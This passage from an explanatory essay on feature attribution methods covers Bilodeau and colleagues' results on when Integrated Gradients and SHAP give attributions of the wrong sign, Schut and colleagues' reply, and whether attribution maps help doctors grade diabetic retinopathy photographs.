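The first condition makes the choice of baseline important. If we move the baseline in the example from 0 to 0.45 and consider only values between 0.4 and 0.6, the attributions become 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B, 0 for C and 0.1 for D, and all four signs are correct. But a baseline this close to the image brings back the saturation problem, since network C gets no attribution even though the pixel raised its score from 0 to 1.

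### How often this happens

Because a worst-case result does not show how common such networks are, Bilodeau and colleagues also considered a simple family of scores, ax^n − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is x = 1. They state that the attribution and the slope have different signs in 25% to 50% of cases whenever the average of X^n over the baselines X is between 1/2 and 1.

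That cannot hold for every such baseline, because the error rate depends heavily on the baseline, even in this simple family. For n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the average of X² is 0.64, and the signs disagree in only about 2% of cases. If the baselines are −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the average is still 0.64, but the signs disagree in about 31% of cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets and computed attributions for 20 examples. To find the correct answers, they changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the effect on the output. IG and SHAP (a method based on the Shapley value) performed close to random guessing. On simple tabular datasets, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) could do better.

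On images, however, the gradient and the other local methods also performed close to chance. Completeness and linearity can't fully explain this result, because the plain gradient is not complete. A change of up to 10% in a single pixel may be too large for a slope to predict its effect, and that effect on the network's output may be small anyway.

For questions like these, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the relevant input changed. For example, to find out whether a network responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark and see whether the score changes.

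### Which uses the theorem leaves open

As Schut and colleagues reply, the theorem limits attributions for some tasks but not for all. The one-pixel example supports this without deletion scores. The attributions of 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the four networks are exactly how much each network's score would fall if the pixel turned black. IG is designed for this kind of comparison between the image and the baseline.

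With more than one pixel, an IG map does not always show what each pixel does alone. For the image (1, 1) and a black baseline, IG gives both pixels 0.5 whether the score is x_1·x_2 or (x_1 + x_2)/2, but blacking out one pixel lowers the first score by 1 and the second by 0.5. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs instead.

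Bilodeau et al. and Schut et al. agree that users should decide exactly what they want to know before choosing a method. The question "Which pixels matter?" is too vague because it could be about small changes to the photograph, the removal of one pixel, or the difference from a baseline.

### Doctors with maps

Another way to judge maps is by whether they help people. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* mentions retinal photographs among the early uses of IG, and cites a 2019 study by Sayres, Taly and colleagues, *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Here, a person grades the photograph for diabetic eye disease with help from a network and its IG map.

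If doctors made better decisions with this help, that would be a good reason to use it, but it would not show that the maps were faithful. The network's grade may cause most of the improvement. Suppose doctors grade 80% of photographs correctly on their own, 86% when they see the network's grade, and 88% when they also see the map. Then the map adds only two of the eight percentage points of improvement.

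Those two points could also come from an unfaithful map. A program that highlighted every lesion, without any access to the network, might help a doctor notice a small haemorrhage, whatever the network had based its grade on. A study could test this by showing some doctors the network's real grade with a map from such a program, or from a network with scrambled weights. If they did as well as doctors with the IG map, the benefit would not depend on the map reflecting the network.

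People may also misread a faithful map. Schut and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misinterpreted the attribution maps they used. A doctor who sees almost no attribution on a dark haemorrhage in an IG map with a black baseline could conclude that the network had overlooked it.

Faithful maps can even make decisions worse. Suppose a network usually grades correctly but relies partly on a bright spot that one hospital's camera leaves on photographs of sicker patients. A faithful map would highlight the spot, and a doctor who saw it might reject a correct grade. This would count as a mistake in the study, even though the map had revealed a fault that could cause wrong grades at a hospital with a different camera.
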